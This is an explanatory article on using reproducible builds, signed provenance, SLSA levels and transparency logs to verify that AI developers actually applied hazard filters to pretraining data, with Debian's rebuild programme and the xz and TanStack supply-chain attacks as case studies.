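# Reproducible builds and software provenance applied to AI training-data pipelines

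## What has to be connected to show that a filter was applied?

Reproducible builds and software provenance are practices for tracing a finished program back to its source code. A build turns source code into a program someone can install. It is reproducible when any party who repeats it from the same source, environment and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical copy. Provenance is a record of what went into a file, which process produced it and on which system. Both practices arose because anyone can read the published source of open-source software, but most users install a ready-made program and cannot tell whether it matches that source.

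Developers of large language models often filter dangerous material, such as text on biological weapons, out of the training data, and some publish the filtering code. An outsider can read the code to learn what it would do, but can't tell from it whether the developer ran it on the data used to train a particular model.

Developers filter data before pretraining, the first stage of training, because knowledge is hard to remove from a model afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on dangerous biology. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (further training) meant to restore that knowledge, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, cut a model's score on a weapons-related test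 from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing gets 25. That removed a third of the model's margin over chance, though only three points. The effect seems to grow with model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in and filtered individual tokens, the words and word fragments in which a model reads text. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with a 7,000th of the computing power; when they filtered whole documents, the factor was about 30. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, increased resistance further by also suppressing the unwanted knowledge during pretraining. Filtering is the usual safeguard for models of biological sequences, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The training data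 of one such model, Evo 2, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and their relatives. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous text that a user pastes into the prompt, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality as obstacles at scale.

Suppose a developer announces that it ran a hazard filter on its entire pretraining corpus and gives an auditor the filter's code. The code searches each document for terms on a list. If a document has two or more matches, a classifier (a small model) scores how dangerous the text looks, and the code drops the document if the score exceeds a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues' filter works in much this way. The auditor reads the code and finds nothing wrong with it, but so far she knows only what it would do if someone ran it.

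Developers commonly claim in prose that they applied a filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recent language model, describes automated filtering "to detect, remove, or redact content", covers personal data and sexual material, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work. A reader has no file to check this description against. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, a position paper that proposes a design but has no results yet, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) make the more general complaint that developers rarely bind their claims about training cryptographically to the artifacts in question. An artifact is any file or set of files that a step produces, such as an installable package or a piece of a filtered corpus.

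### The vocabulary of records

A corpus is usually too large to handle as one file, so developers split it into shards. Twenty million documents might be divided into 4,000 shards of 5,000 documents each, with names like shard-0001. Before a model can process a shard, a program has to tokenize it, converting the text into whole numbers, one for each token. For example, "unfiltered text" might become 403, 28119, 2201. The file of numbers looks nothing like the file of text, so an auditor who knows only the text shards cannot recognise the tokenized ones without a record that connects the two.

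A cryptographic hash is a function that takes input of any length and returns a short value of fixed length, called the digest. Changing one letter of the input gives an unrelated digest. Under the widely used SHA-256, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A digest can therefore identify a file's exact contents, provided that nobody can construct two files with the same digest. The older hash MD5 doesn't meet this condition. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, a set of industry guidelines for protecting software between source and user) describes an attack in which someone crafts a malicious file with the same MD5 digest as a harmless one. With a secure hash, an auditor who has the digest of shard-0001 can check whether a file she is given is that shard, but she learns nothing from the digest about what the shard contains. A manifest,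 which lists all the files with their digests, identifies the contents of the whole corpus in the same way, and a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes, can condense that list into one value.

A digital signature links a digest to a person or system. The holder of a private key computes the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If an engineer signs the digest of shard-0001 and somebody later deletes a comma from the shard, the check fails. But her signature could mean that she produced the shard, that it passed the filter, or that the training team may use it. According to SLSA, a raw signature conveys a single bit of information, and the signer and the checker have to agree beforehand on what that bit means.

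An attestation is a signed statement that identifies an artifact by its digest and makes an explicit claim about it, for example that the file with digest 9f3c… contains no document scoring above 0.9 on version 4 of the classifier. Signed provenance is an attestation about an artifact's origins, for example that the program with digest 71b0… produced the file with digest 9f3c… from raw shard 0001, using a threshold of 0.9, on the developer's data cluster. (SLSA warns against confusing these attestations with remote attestation, a trusted-computing term for a machine supplying signed evidence of its own state.) The signature establishes who made the statement and is responsible for it, but nothing in the format prevents the statement from being false.

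The last piece is the transparency log, a public record where people can add entries but can't alter or delete them without detection. In Sigstore's Rekor, for example, software projects record signed information about their releases, anyone can query the log, and auditors monitor it to confirm that past entries have not changed or disappeared. If a developer logged the digest of its manifest in March and produced an altered manifest when questioned in September, the digests would not match. The log is useful because it holds the developer to an account given early, although it preserves false entries as securely as true ones.

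### Four links from code to model

Four links connect the code the auditor read to the trained model, and if any one of them breaks, the developer's claim is unsupported.

Linking a running program to its source code is almost the same problem in data pipelines as in other software. Debian, the volunteer project behind one of the main versions of the Linux operating system, points out that anyone can inspect source code for malicious flaws, but that it gives users binary packages, which are already compiled. SLSA describes the same worry as whether "the code that you run is actually the code that you scanned". Attackers have exploited this gap. In one of SLSA's examples, someone published a version of a program, The Great Suspender, that did not come from its purported source. Reproducible Builds, a project devoted to the problem, proposes making the same source always give identical output,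 so that several independent parties can build the program, compare digests and treat any that differs from the rest as suspect. Its *Definitions* requires every artifact that the software's authors or distributors specify to match bit by bit.

Engineers often write data filters in languages like Python that run directly from source, so a filter may never go through a compiler. The program that ran can still easily differ from the source the auditor read. This happens when an engineer fixes a bug on the cluster without saving the fix to the shared repository, or when a machine loads a different version of the text-matching library. The auditor is also worse placed than a Debian user, who has the package on disk and can hash it at any time. The filter ran in the developer's data centre, possibly months ago, and the auditor has neither the program nor its output, so she needs a record from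 the time of the run as well as a method of comparison.

Even if the right program ran, what it removed depends on the filter configuration, which is everything besides code that affects the result, such as word lists, classifier weights, thresholds and settings. The second link ties the program and its configuration to one particular run. With an empty word list, the filter in the example would process every document, finish without an error and delete nothing. Chen and colleagues tuned their classifier's threshold to trade safety against usefulness, and reported their main result at 0.939. A developer could truthfully say that it used a published filter even if it had set the threshold so high that the filter removed almost nothing. SLSA lists the software equivalent as a separate threat, in which a build uses the correct source but a compiler option injects unwanted behaviour. Under SLSA,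 whoever checks the provenance should compare all of the build's outside settings with the expected ones.

The record next has to connect the run to the output shards by showing that these files, and no others, are what the run wrote. Storage is the weak point. An attacker with leaked credentials once bypassed the build process of Codecov, a code-testing service, by putting a malicious file directly into the storage bucket from which customers downloaded its software. For a corpus, accidents are probably more likely than attacks. A job might fail on 40 shards out of 4,000, and someone might copy the raw versions across to get the pipeline moving. Or a team might refill the corpus after filtering, as O'Brien and colleagues did with documents that their classifier had approved, but take the replacements from a source that never went through the filter. In both cases, every shard that the run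 did write would still match its digest, so checking those digests would not reveal the problem.

The final link connects the shards to the data the training job read. The job's data loader, which reads shards and assembles them into batches, is usually given a path, and the files at that path can change. The folder "corpus-v3" can hold filtered files on Monday and raw ones on Tuesday. Software release labels have the same problem. In one of SLSA's cases, an adversary moves the label for version 1.2 to malicious code, and everyone who asks for 1.2 gets it. Pretraining may also run in stages with different data. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion more from a mix richer in specialised material. A record that covered only the first stage would miss the one where biology papers are more likely to appear.

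This link is harder than it looks, since the developer's claim is one of absence. To show that a job read a certain shard, one entry is enough. To show that it read no unfiltered text, the record has to list everything the job read, and the auditor needs some reason to believe that the list is complete. (Whether the weights that the developer released came out of that job is a further question, which Tan and colleagues would address by recording the digests of a run's outputs.)

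Existing proposals for keeping such records cover some links better than others. Tan and colleagues list six things that a claim about training should record, including the versions or digests of datasets, the training scripts and configuration, and a snapshot of the software environment. These describe the training job and its inputs, but none of the six is specifically for the filtering run that produced the dataset. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) starts earlier in the pipeline and proposes recording at least the sources of each part of the corpus, the policies for filtering and removing duplicates, and the dataset versions that enter training. However, a filtering policy describes what the developer meant to remove, while linking the program to the run requires the exact word list and threshold.

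### Whom the record guards against

How useful a complete set of these records would be depends on who might want to falsify it. An outside attacker is the easiest to defend against, because the developer is the victim and wants to detect the tampering. In the attack on SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, intruders compromised the build system and planted malicious behaviour in each build while the source code stayed clean. An intruder in a data pipeline might put removed documents back or add new ones. The developer can defend itself with its own checks, such as having the training job refuse any shard whose digest is missing from a signed manifest. The intruder then has to steal a signing key as well as gain write access to storage.

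An employee already has access, as did the contractor in SLSA's example, who added code to the repository of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, that redirected funds to themself. If engineers sign their own records, a dishonest one can sign a false record. The system that runs the filter should therefore write and sign the provenance with a key the engineers can't reach, and a second person should approve every change to the code or the word list. These measures don't stop two colleagues acting together or a reviewer who approves changes without looking, and by its own account SLSA addresses neither. Careless mistakes are easier to catch. An engineer who points a job at the wrong folder isn't trying to defeat the check, so even an unsigned record would reveal the mistake to anyone who looked at it.

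Reproducible Builds adds a case between the employee and the employer, in which an honest developer is under duress. Attackers use political pressure, blackmail and threats of violence, as well as hacking, against people who release software. They have less to gain from threats when outsiders can rebuild the program and would notice a tampered copy.

The developer owns the machines, storage and keys and employs everyone who operates them, so it could run the published filter, sign accurate provenance for every output shard, and train on the raw corpus anyway. It could also sign provenance for a run that never took place. Signatures that stop an intruder don't prevent this, because the developer holds the keys. SLSA does not directly address producers who set out to deceive, such as the maker of SpySheriff, a malicious program presented as anti-spyware, and it offers no solution to them for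 closed-source software. The buyer must find some other basis for trust, such as a large community of people reading the code or a company with enough to lose in court or in reputation.

An auditor who doubts the developer therefore needs evidence that the developer could not have produced alone. A rebuilder, an independent party that repeats the filtering on the same raw shards and compares digests, would provide some of this evidence if the developer gave it access to the raw corpus. A log entry made before the dispute would provide more. A trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can sign a statement of which code it is running, might also help, though the auditor would then have to trust the chip's maker.

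## How does Debian check that a package came from its source?

Debian's volunteers have worked for more than a decade on linking programs to their source code, and they now test nearly every package by rebuilding it. They follow the Reproducible Builds definition, which requires the specified output to match bit for bit. The authors or distributors who claim that a build is reproducible decide which features of the environment matter, such as library versions, compiler options and language settings. They also decide which output has to match, which usually includes packages but not build logs. Reproducible Builds prefers a short list of environment features. A build that works only with one exact set of 300 packages still meets the definition, but fewer people will manage to repeat it than a build that works with any recent compiler.

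### One package, from build to comparison

Debian distributes programs as packages, which are files ending in .deb. When a developer uploads the source of a package, one of Debian's build machines compiles it and also writes a .buildinfo file. According to *Formal definition*, a page of the project's documentation, this file records which source was built, which packages the build produced and the exact version of every package it used. The auditor in the filtering example has no equivalent record.

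Holger Levsen's talk *reproduce.debian.net* (Hamburg, 9 May 2026) described a service of the same name that tries to rebuild every package in recent Debian releases. The service runs rebuilderd, a program that watches a distribution's official repository and calls debrebuild for each package in it. Debrebuild reads the package's .buildinfo file. Then debootsnap finds the listed versions in an archive of old packages, mmdebstrap installs them into a minimal Debian system, and sbuild compiles the source inside that system. If Debian's build machine used version 15.2.0-4 of the compiler and the current version is 15.2.0-9, the rebuild still uses 15.2.0-4.

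Finally, rebuilderd compares the new package with the one on Debian's server, and the check fails if even one byte differs. The digests of the two files don't show where the difference is, so developers use diffoscope, which unpacks both packages and any archives inside them, then prints the differences in readable form. The difference might be a date in a manual page or a changed instruction in a compiled program.

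Some mismatches still take guesswork to explain. The May report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes inconsistent results from rebuilding the package condor. Vagrant Cascadian, a Debian developer, followed a hunch and found that the build copied the version number of the running kernel, the core of the operating system, into the package. Installing the right packages doesn't recreate the kernel, because it belongs to the machine that hosts the build.

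A list of versions is also useful only while somebody keeps copies of those versions. F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, tests whether apps are reproducible when it publishes them. In a study summarised in the July report from Reproducible Builds (2026), Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had passed this test. They could build 83 percent, and 94 percent of those still matched, so about 78 percent passed a second time. Missing dependencies caused 76 percent of the failed builds. Debian is better placed because it archives its old packages. A developer who wanted to rerun a data filter a year later would need a similar archive of old libraries and the classifier's weights.

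### Building a package twice in different conditions

The project also runs an older stress test, called variance testing, which it started in 2015. The test machines build each package twice under deliberately different conditions and compare the results. One of the tools, disorderfs, is a file system that lists files in a disordered way, so that a build that depends on the order of files in a folder fails the test.

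A package can pass either test and fail the other. If a program contains the name of the folder it was compiled in, the stress test finds a difference because it builds the program in two folders, but a rebuild in the folder that Debian used will match. If an intruder controls one of Debian's build machines and adds malicious code to everything it compiles, the package can still pass the stress test, which doesn't use that machine, even though the file that users download is infected. Only a rebuild of the distributed file reveals the problem, which is why Reproducible Builds calls this "small-sounding distinction" essential.

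Paul Gevers, a member of the team that manages Debian's releases, concedes that some people call the rebuild test easy, but argues in *Re: bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026) that what matters to users is whether anyone can reproduce the binaries they actually run. The stress test's builds can differ from those binaries. Its machines had been building the compiler gcc without profile-guided optimization, which tunes a program using measurements from trial runs. Cascadian switched it back on in May to avoid "a false sense of reproducibility".

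### Why two honest builds differ

Levsen's slide on the usual causes of differences between builds lists "timestamps" six times, "build paths" twice, and then "all the rest". Many build tools write the current date into their output, and archive formats store each file's modification time, so two builds a minute apart can differ. Reproducible Builds' *Timestamps* advises leaving dates out where possible, because a build's date is a poor guide to which source or tools went into it.

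When build output has to include a date, the standard solution is to take it from SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, an environment variable (a named setting that programs can read). Reproducible Builds (2015) specified its value as the number of seconds since the start of 1970 and required it to depend only on the source. Debian can take the value from the latest entry in a package's changelog. If that entry is dated 3 March 2026, 12:00 UTC, the value is 1772539200, and every tool that follows the specification writes 3 March whether the build runs in March or October. A separate rule, called clamping, covers the dates of files inside an archive. A file last changed in 2024 keeps its date, but a file dated after 3 March, presumably produced by the build, gets 3 March instead.

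For tools that ignore the variable, developers can run strip-nondeterminism on the finished package to remove or standardise the dates. They can also use libfaketime, which intercepts a program's requests for the time and returns a fixed time. This is riskier because some programs measure how much time has passed. In the Tor Browser, libfaketime interfered with parallel compilation and made builds differ.

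Build paths get into programs mainly through debugging information, which records the source file each piece of compiled code came from. According to the Debian Wiki, the obvious fixes have drawbacks. If everyone has to build in the same folder, nobody can run two builds side by side without extra isolation, and people without permission to use that folder can't check the result. If the compiler ignores paths, debugging tools have more trouble finding the right source file.

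A file system may list the same folder in a different order on another machine, so a build that packs files in the order listed can produce a different archive from identical contents. Builds can avoid this by sorting the list first, with fixed language settings because alphabetical order varies between languages. There are many other causes, each of them rare. In recent months developers have catalogued a font tool whose output depends on the time zone, packages that include their own log files, and a code generator that inserts random identifiers.

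Fixing faults like these one at a time is slow, and ecosystems that haven't done so get much worse results. In another study that Reproducible Builds summarises, Dietrich and colleagues examined 12,180 popular releases of Python packages. Two automated rebuilding tools produced identical files for only 15.4 and 19.1 percent of them. A data filter written in Python could have the same problem. The researchers then built daleq4py, which converts both packages to a standard form before comparing them. Where the source code was equivalent, it accepted 60.2 and 78.9 percent of the rebuilds. Its users have to trust its rules about which differences are harmless, whereas comparing digests needs no such judgement.

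A company would probably run its filter inside a container image, which bundles a program with everything it needs. According to Reproducible Builds' *Formal definition*, there is no specified way to get from such an image back to its source. A classifier whose scores shift slightly between runs would be a harder problem still, because sorting a list or fixing a date wouldn't remove that variation.

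### How much of Debian passes

New package versions enter a collection called unstable, then move to testing, which eventually becomes the next release, Debian 14 (forky). The current release is trixie. Levsen gave the following rebuild results on 9 May 2026. The middle column covers packages that Debian labels arch:all, which contain the same files for every kind of processor. The label amd64 refers to ordinary 64-bit Intel and AMD processors. The numbers in brackets show how many source packages failed.

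| Collection | arch:all | amd64 |
|---|---|---|
| forky | 98.3% (419) | 97.2% (512) |
| unstable | 98.0% (515) | 97.6% (469) |
| trixie | 91.7% (2,001) | 95.6% (803) |
| trixie-security | 82.9% (17) | 82.7% (15) |
| trixie-backports | 79.5% (53) | 83.5% (32) |

Trixie probably lags because Debian changes little in a release once it is out, so most later fixes reach only forky. The security updates do worse, and although they involve only a few source packages, those are the ones administrators are most anxious to install quickly. In forky, most other processor types had results close to amd64's, with arm64 at 97.7 percent, but ppc64el and riscv64 were at 91.1 and 91.6 percent. Riscv64 had only 338 failing source packages, fewer than amd64, so part of its shortfall may be packages that the service had not yet rebuilt.

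The stress test gives lower numbers, partly because it also counts packages that don't compile. For forky on amd64, 95.2 percent of source packages passed at the end of May and 95.4 percent in late June.

Users can check their own computers with the command debian-repro-status. On the machine in Levsen's example, 60 of 2,268 installed packages were not reproducible, which makes the system 97.35 percent reproducible. Smaller systems can do better. Reproducible Builds (2026) reports that in June the developer kpcyrd noticed that Debian's basic container image for unstable had reached 100 percent. The Debian installer also became reproducible for the first time that month. By Levsen's count, developers had fixed 4,347 reproducibility bugs by May and had 262 patches waiting. They made most of the fixes in the original projects, so other distributions also benefit.

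### From "should" to "must"

Levsen called full reproducibility "a political decision and nothing technical". Since 2017, Debian's policy has been that packages *should* build reproducibly. In Debian's usage, this recommendation means that a package that doesn't has a bug, but the bug doesn't keep it out of a release.

In *bits from the release team*, Paul Gevers (2026) announced on 10 May that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". Since 9 May, Britney, the program that moves packages from unstable to testing, has held back any new package that reproduce.debian.net can't reproduce. It also holds back a new version of an existing package if the version in testing was reproducible and the new one isn't.

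Maintainers who can't fix a package can ask the release team for an exception and explain why. The team can also put groups of packages on an allowlist, as it has done with the small packages the installer uses, and can ignore results from particular processor types. Debian ships debugging information in separate packages, and Gevers noted that the automated comparison doesn't currently include them. This sometimes puzzles maintainers, because a difference in the debugging information can change an identifier in the main program without the comparison showing the cause.

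The block also exempts packages that were already in testing and have never been reproducible, which account for most of the failures in the table. The team doesn't yet consider these failures serious enough to delay a release, and doesn't remove the packages automatically. Levsen said Debian would be "rather liberal" with them in forky, and asked his audience whether the release after it, duke, should allow none at all. The policy's wording may change to "must" by 2027, though the release team plans to enforce the rule before then. Two days after his talk, Levsen (2026) wrote in *bits from the release team (Debian)* that he expected it to take "a few more years" before all 42,000 source packages in a Debian release are reproducible on eight types of processor.

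### The xz backdoor

A rebuild compares a package with its source, so it can't find anything wrong with the source. Levsen notes in his slides that insecure software remains insecure when its build is reproducible. The backdoor an attacker planted in xz in 2024 is a good test of how much this limitation matters.

Xz is a set of compression tools, and most Linux systems include its library, liblzma. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for about two years, became one of its maintainers and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden backdoor. On Debian and some other systems, the SSH server, which handles remote logins, loads this library indirectly. The backdoor let the holder of a particular private key run commands on such a machine. The infected versions reached Debian's unstable and testing collections but no stable release. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft,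 discovered the backdoor while investigating why his SSH logins had become about half a second slower, and he published his findings on 29 March 2024.

The attacker had hidden the malicious code in the project's public repository, inside two files that looked like sample archives for testing. The script that extracted the code during a build was only in the release archive, the bundle of source files that a project publishes with each version. The script acted only during builds of Debian packages, or of packages in Red Hat's RPM format, for 64-bit Intel or AMD machines.

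Debian built its package from the release archive. Independent rebuilders would therefore have started with the same script and sample files, met the script's conditions and produced the same infected library, bit for bit. The stress test would also have missed the backdoor, since both of its builds would have contained it. In the SolarWinds attack, by contrast, a rebuild on a clean machine would have produced a different program.

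A check one step earlier, between the repository and the release archive, would have had a better chance of catching the xz backdoor. Lucas Nussbaum, a Debian developer, has since set up two services for such checks. The first, orig-check, tries to regenerate the release archives that Debian starts from, as Reproducible Builds (2025) described in its December report. The second, debaudit, verifies the integrity and reproducibility of source packages, according to Jean-Pierre Giraud's announcement for Debian. Comparing xz's release archive with its repository would have flagged the script as missing from the repository. It is less clear that anyone would have investigated, because release archives routinely contain generated files that the repository lacks. Even a perfect match would not have ruled out the attack, because Jia Tan was a maintainer and could have put the script in the repository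 too, at the risk that another developer would read it.

Muto and Suzaki, in a paper that Reproducible Builds summarises, object more broadly that rebuilding can't show whether a build used the intended tools and inputs, and may repeat a compromised build without anyone noticing. They propose recording which files the original build opens. For xz, such a record might have shown the build reading sample archives it didn't need, although someone would still have had to recognise that as suspicious. A compromised compiler poses a similar problem, because if it is among the packages listed in the .buildinfo file, every rebuilder installs it.

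The same limit applies to a data filter. If its word list omits a toxin's name, everyone who repeats the run will get identical shards that still contain the documents about that toxin.

### Why Debian wants more rebuilders

The block on migration currently depends on the results of one service. Levsen asked his audience whether they really wanted to put all their trust in him, and urged them to set up their own rebuilders. He counted five or six rebuilderd instances for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. According to the Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Reproducible Build*, a build counts as verified once an independent party has reproduced it.

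An attacker who compromises Debian's build machine must also plant the same change on every rebuilder, or at least one will report a mismatch. This is harder with five rebuilders run by different people on different hardware than with one. Rebuilders don't need Debian's permission or its signing keys, because the source, the .buildinfo files and the packages are all public.

In June, developers demonstrated repro-threshold, which lets users require that a chosen number of rebuilders on a list, say two out of three, have reproduced a package. During installation, the program requests signed attestations from the rebuilders and stops if the package or any of its dependencies has too few. A strict threshold is harder to fool, but one rebuilder that is offline or out of date can then block an update. Levsen also wants rebuilders to publish their results in transparency logs so that people can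 compare them.

Rebuilders sometimes get different results without any tampering. In May, a user called cen noticed that Arch Linux's rebuilder listed the text-search program grep as reproducible while cen's own did not. The build downloads translations from the internet, and these can change between builds. Cen suggested that rebuilders repeat successful builds at growing intervals, because a package that matches soon after its release may stop matching later.

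## What does a SLSA level promise, and where does the promise stop?

Debian's rebuilders can repeat a build because the source, build records and finished packages are all public. Under SLSA, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, the system that runs a build signs a record of what it did, and users check that record instead of repeating the build. A platform can use independent rebuilders to meet SLSA's requirements, but SLSA doesn't insist on them, partly because of closed-source software. The owner of such software would have to show the source to several outside rebuilders, which many companies would refuse to do, or run several separate rebuilders in-house, which would probably cost too much.

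SLSA follows the principle "trust platforms, verify artifacts". A security engineer examines a build platform once, thoroughly, and decides how far to trust the key it signs with. After that, software can automatically check every package from that platform. Users depend on a few well-examined platforms rather than on the thousands of developers who can upload packages.

SLSA version 1.2, released in November 2025, has a Build Track with three levels and a Source Track with four. The first draft of SLSA had a single scale, and its top level required reproducible builds and a complete list of dependencies. Version 1.0 kept only the build requirements, and version 1.2 brought back requirements for source code. A stricter Build Level 4 is still only an idea. SLSA is also developing tracks for build environments and dependencies.

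### What each Build Level requires

A build platform's customer writes the build steps, SLSA's term for the commands that turn source into a package. A separate part of the platform, the control plane, starts each job and, from Level 2, produces its provenance. The levels differ mainly in how well the platform protects the provenance from the build steps.

Build Level 1 requires only provenance that identifies the package by its digest and describes which platform built it, by what process and from what main inputs. The provenance can be unsigned and incomplete, and SLSA calls it "trivial to bypass or forge". It is useful for catching mistakes. If an engineer accidentally releases a package built from a change she never sent to the shared repository, anyone who compares the provenance with the repository will notice.

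At Build Level 2, the build must run on a hosted platform rather than on somebody's own computer, and the platform must generate and sign the provenance itself. This stops tampering after the build, because someone who replaces a package in storage, as the Codecov attacker did, can't make the new file match the signed digest. It also stops outsiders from passing off an impostor package under a plausible name, because they can't obtain provenance that points to the real project's repository. Level 2 protects less against the developers who use the platform. The platform must have some control that prevents build steps from tampering with the provenance, but SLSA sets no minimum strength for it. At this level, the control is meant to deter people who would risk their job or a lawsuit by evading it.

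Build Level 3 adds isolation. Build steps must not be able to reach the key that signs the provenance. Builds that run at the same time must not affect each other, and each build must start in a fresh environment with nothing left over from earlier ones. Platforms may keep a cache of downloaded or partly processed files to save time, and a build must not be able to plant false entries there for another build to use (cache poisoning). These protections stop an attacker who has stolen a developer's upload password, or who controls one build on the platform, from tampering with another build while it runs.

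Level 3 doesn't cover a malicious platform administrator, who might be able to run any code on the platform and use the signing key. SLSA tells users to consider this risk before trusting a platform. Level 3 also doesn't restrict what the customer's own build does, so the build steps may download anything from the internet or hand work to machines outside the platform. According to the specification, Level 3 is limited to ensuring that "a well-intentioned build runs securely".

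### The Source Track and verification summaries

A perfect record under SLSA's Build Track connects a package to a particular version of its source, but it doesn't show how the code got into the repository. Attackers once broke into the server that hosted the source code of the programming language PHP and inserted two malicious changes, which a secure build platform would have compiled correctly.

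At Source Level 1, a project keeps its code in a version control system, which stores every revision (a snapshot of all the files) under its own identifier. At Level 2, nobody can rewrite the history of a protected branch, and whenever someone makes a new revision, the system that hosts the repository issues a record of who made it and which rules applied. At Level 3, the hosting system must continuously enforce the organisation's own rules, such as requiring every change to pass the tests before it enters the main branch. At Level 4, two trusted people must agree to every change, so the contractor in the SushiSwap case would have needed a colleague's approval.

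The rules count only while they are in force. If a project turns off mandatory testing for an afternoon, it can claim continuous testing only from the first revision after turning it back on. However, an organisation can exempt an automated tool from two-person review. If the law or privacy rules require it, the organisation can also remove material from the history without leaving a public record of what it removed.

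Hosting systems work so differently that SLSA lets each one choose the format of its source records. A user might therefore need to understand several formats to check one program. To avoid this, someone with access to the detailed records can examine them and sign a verification summary attestation, a short statement that identifies the revision, the checker, the time, the policy applied, the result and the levels reached. The user then checks one signature instead of every record.

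The same format works for builds. In its analysis of an attack described below, SLSA points out that few organisations can check every attestation for all the packages their software depends on. It proposes that a trusted verifier check them and publish one signed result. Users then rely on the verifier's honesty and competence. A summary would also suit an auditor who can inspect confidential records but can't publish them.

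### What a provenance record contains

Suppose GitHub's build service compiles a small program from the repository octocat/hello-world, an example that SLSA uses in its documentation. The main fields of the provenance might look like this.

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| subject | The output files and their digests | hello-world.tar.gz, digest 4be1… |
| buildType | The kind of build process | A GitHub Actions workflow |
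| externalParameters | Inputs chosen by whoever started the build | Repository octocat/hello-world, branch main |
| resolvedDependencies | Files the build fetched, with digests | Revision 7fd1a60b… of the repository |
| builder.id | The platform that ran the build | GitHub's hosted machines |

The record is an attestation in the statement format of in-toto, a framework for recording the steps of a software pipeline.

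The *subject* identifies the artifact, so a checker starts by hashing the file she has and comparing digests. Even at Level 3, the build steps may supply the output's digest without the control plane verifying it. Verifying it would add little, because a build could always copy an input file to its outputs unchanged, and it would then truthfully have produced that file. The record is useful because it connects the digest to the other fields.

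The *build type* points to documentation on how to interpret the parameters. Without it, a checker who saw the value "release" might not know whether it named a branch or a script.

*External parameters* are inputs that an attacker could try to manipulate, so SLSA treats them as untrusted. At Level 3 the list must be complete, and a checker should reject any unrecognised parameter. SLSA advises developers to keep the list short by moving settings into files in the repository. If someone types a compiler option by hand for each build, a checker has to examine it every time, but if the option is in a file next to the source, checking the revision also checks the option. A filter's threshold could also go into a file. The platform can record its own settings as *internal parameters*, which users who already trust the platform don't need to check.

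In the example, the branch is an external parameter and the revision is a *resolved dependency*. The person who started the build requested "main", which changes whenever someone adds code, and the platform recorded the exact revision it found there. Other dependencies might be compilers, libraries and scripts. Even at Level 3, SLSA requires only a best effort to list these dependencies. If a build downloads a script and that script downloads an archive, the record should list both, but a record that omits the archive can still meet Level 3. The list is therefore evidence of which files the build used, but the auditor of a data filter needs to know that a file wasn't used, and a missing entry is poor evidence of that.

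The *builder identity* represents everything users must trust for the build to be faithful, including the platform's hardware, software and staff. Under SLSA, it is meant to be the only thing that determines the Build Level. The record has no separate field for a level, so each checker keeps a list of recognised platforms and the highest level to which she trusts each one. In one of SLSA's examples, a platform's identifier contains "l3", but the checker trusts the platform only to Level 2.

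According to SLSA, provenance "doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". To check a package, the user verifies the signature, compares the digest, looks up the platform, and compares the repository, build type and parameters with what she expects. The expected values may come from the software's producer or from the repository itself. A user who has neither source can accept the first version she sees and investigate if a later version's provenance differs, but this works only if the first version was sound.

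### Signing without a stored key

A signature is only as secure as its private key, and the longer a project keeps a key, the more time thieves have to steal it. Sigstore, the signing service that includes the Rekor transparency log mentioned earlier, lets projects sign without keeping a long-term key. People call this keyless signing, although it uses a key for a few minutes.

When a job starts on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated tasks, it can ask GitHub for an identity token. The token is a signed statement identifying the job's repository and its workflow, the file that lists the task's steps. The job then creates a temporary key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to the workflow and expires within minutes. The job signs its provenance and deletes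 the private key. Because Rekor records the signature, a user can confirm a year later that the job signed while the certificate was valid.

Npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, accepts the same kind of token as permission to upload a package, so a project doesn't need to store a signing key or an npm password. But anyone who copies the token can use it while it is valid, so its security depends on which code can run inside the job that receives it.

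### The TanStack attack of 11 May 2026

TanStack is a collection of open-source libraries for building web applications. The most popular affected package had over 12.7 million downloads a week, according to Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. TanStack published its packages through GitHub Actions and signed their provenance through Sigstore.

SLSA's account of the attack describes three weaknesses that the attackers used in sequence. The first was in a workflow that ran automatically when anyone proposed a change to TanStack's code. The workflow ran code from outsiders' copies of the repository with the privileges of TanStack's own repository. The attackers only had to propose a change to run their code, and didn't need a stolen password as earlier attackers in the same campaign had.

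The second weakness was that GitHub Actions let the workflow that handled proposed changes share a cache with the workflow that published releases. The attackers' code put altered files in that cache. Unit 42 found that the files sat unused for eight hours, until a TanStack maintainer made an ordinary change and the release workflow started. The release workflow then loaded the altered files.

The attackers' code was running inside the release job. GitHub had allowed this job to request an identity token, and the token was in the machine's memory. The code copied the token and used it to publish packages directly to npm. The project's own publishing step never ran because its tests had failed.

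According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of TanStack's security advisory in a public vulnerability database, the attackers released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two for each, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. They hadn't changed the release workflow itself, so someone reading that file would have found nothing wrong.

Anyone who installed one of these versions ran a program that stole passwords, access tokens and cryptographic keys. The program also published infected versions of any other npm packages the victim maintained. By the end of the day, Unit 42 had counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages, including the official JavaScript client of the AI company Mistral. The attack also reached Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reported that the damage was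 limited to its GitHub environment and that nobody had gained access to customers' production systems.

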